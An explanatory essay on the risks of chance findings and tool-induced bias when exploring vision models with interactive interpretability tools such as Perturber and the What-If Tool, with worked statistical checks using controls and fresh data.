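A tool that responds immediately makes it easy to keep trying edits until one gives the expected result. As with testing many regions, that result may be due to chance. If each unimportant edit has a 5% chance of producing a striking drop, 20 independent edits have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A tool with 20 controls also gives the user 190 pairs of controls to try. If the user reports only the striking edit, readers cannot know how many others came before it.

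Free exploration is still useful for finding ideas to test. Five machine learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the Perturber paper, tried the tool. One described the aim as "How can I break a model?" Sietzen and colleagues asked the participants to state their intention and any hypothesis before each action, which made it possible to see when an expectation failed. For example, one participant expected a network trained on images in painting styles to be more sensitive to blur than a standard network, but in the chosen scene it was not.

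Sietzen and colleagues then tested some of the observations on another type of network. Two participants had noticed that a network trained to resist adversarial attacks seemed sensitive to backgrounds. On photographs with backgrounds chosen to mislead, such a network was right 12.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a standard network and 11.1% for guessing. Three participants had noticed a similar sensitivity to geometric changes, such as zooming or rotating. When the researchers turned the camera around four objects, the attack-resistant network's scores varied more than the standard network's for three of them.

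The background test is the stronger check because it used new photographs, while the rotation test reused Perturber's own 3D models. The researchers tested only selected observations, so their results don't show how many of the others would have been confirmed.

A tool's settings can also steer the user towards certain findings. Students at MIT used the What-If Tool on a model they had trained to predict whether Boston police would search or frisk a person they had stopped. For many records, the most similar record with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer involved, apart from the date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

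The tool's similarity measure probably contributed to this result. When two records have different values for a categorical feature, the tool increases their distance by the probability that two random records would share a value for that feature. If there were 200 equally active officers, a different officer would add only 0.005, while a different value for a feature split evenly between two groups would add 0.5. The search would therefore tend to find records that differ in the officer, even if other features affected the prediction more. The officer may still have mattered, but ranking the features requires changing each one in the same records and comparing the effects.

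Another useful check is to look for the same pattern in other data. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to edit three faces until a classifier changed its label from "young" to "old". All three faces gained eyeglasses. Glasses were much more common among people labelled "old" in the training data, so the classifier could have learned this association. One could test this by adding only glasses to new faces and, as a control, changing only the hair colour.

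The same approach works for any finding from free exploration. The user writes down the edit, the tracked output and the control, then tests them unchanged on inputs not used in the exploration. Suppose the edit lowers the output more than the control does in 16 of 20 new photographs. If the edit and the control were equally likely to have the larger effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 0.6% of the time. For 12 of 20, the figure is 25%, so the original finding could easily have been luck.
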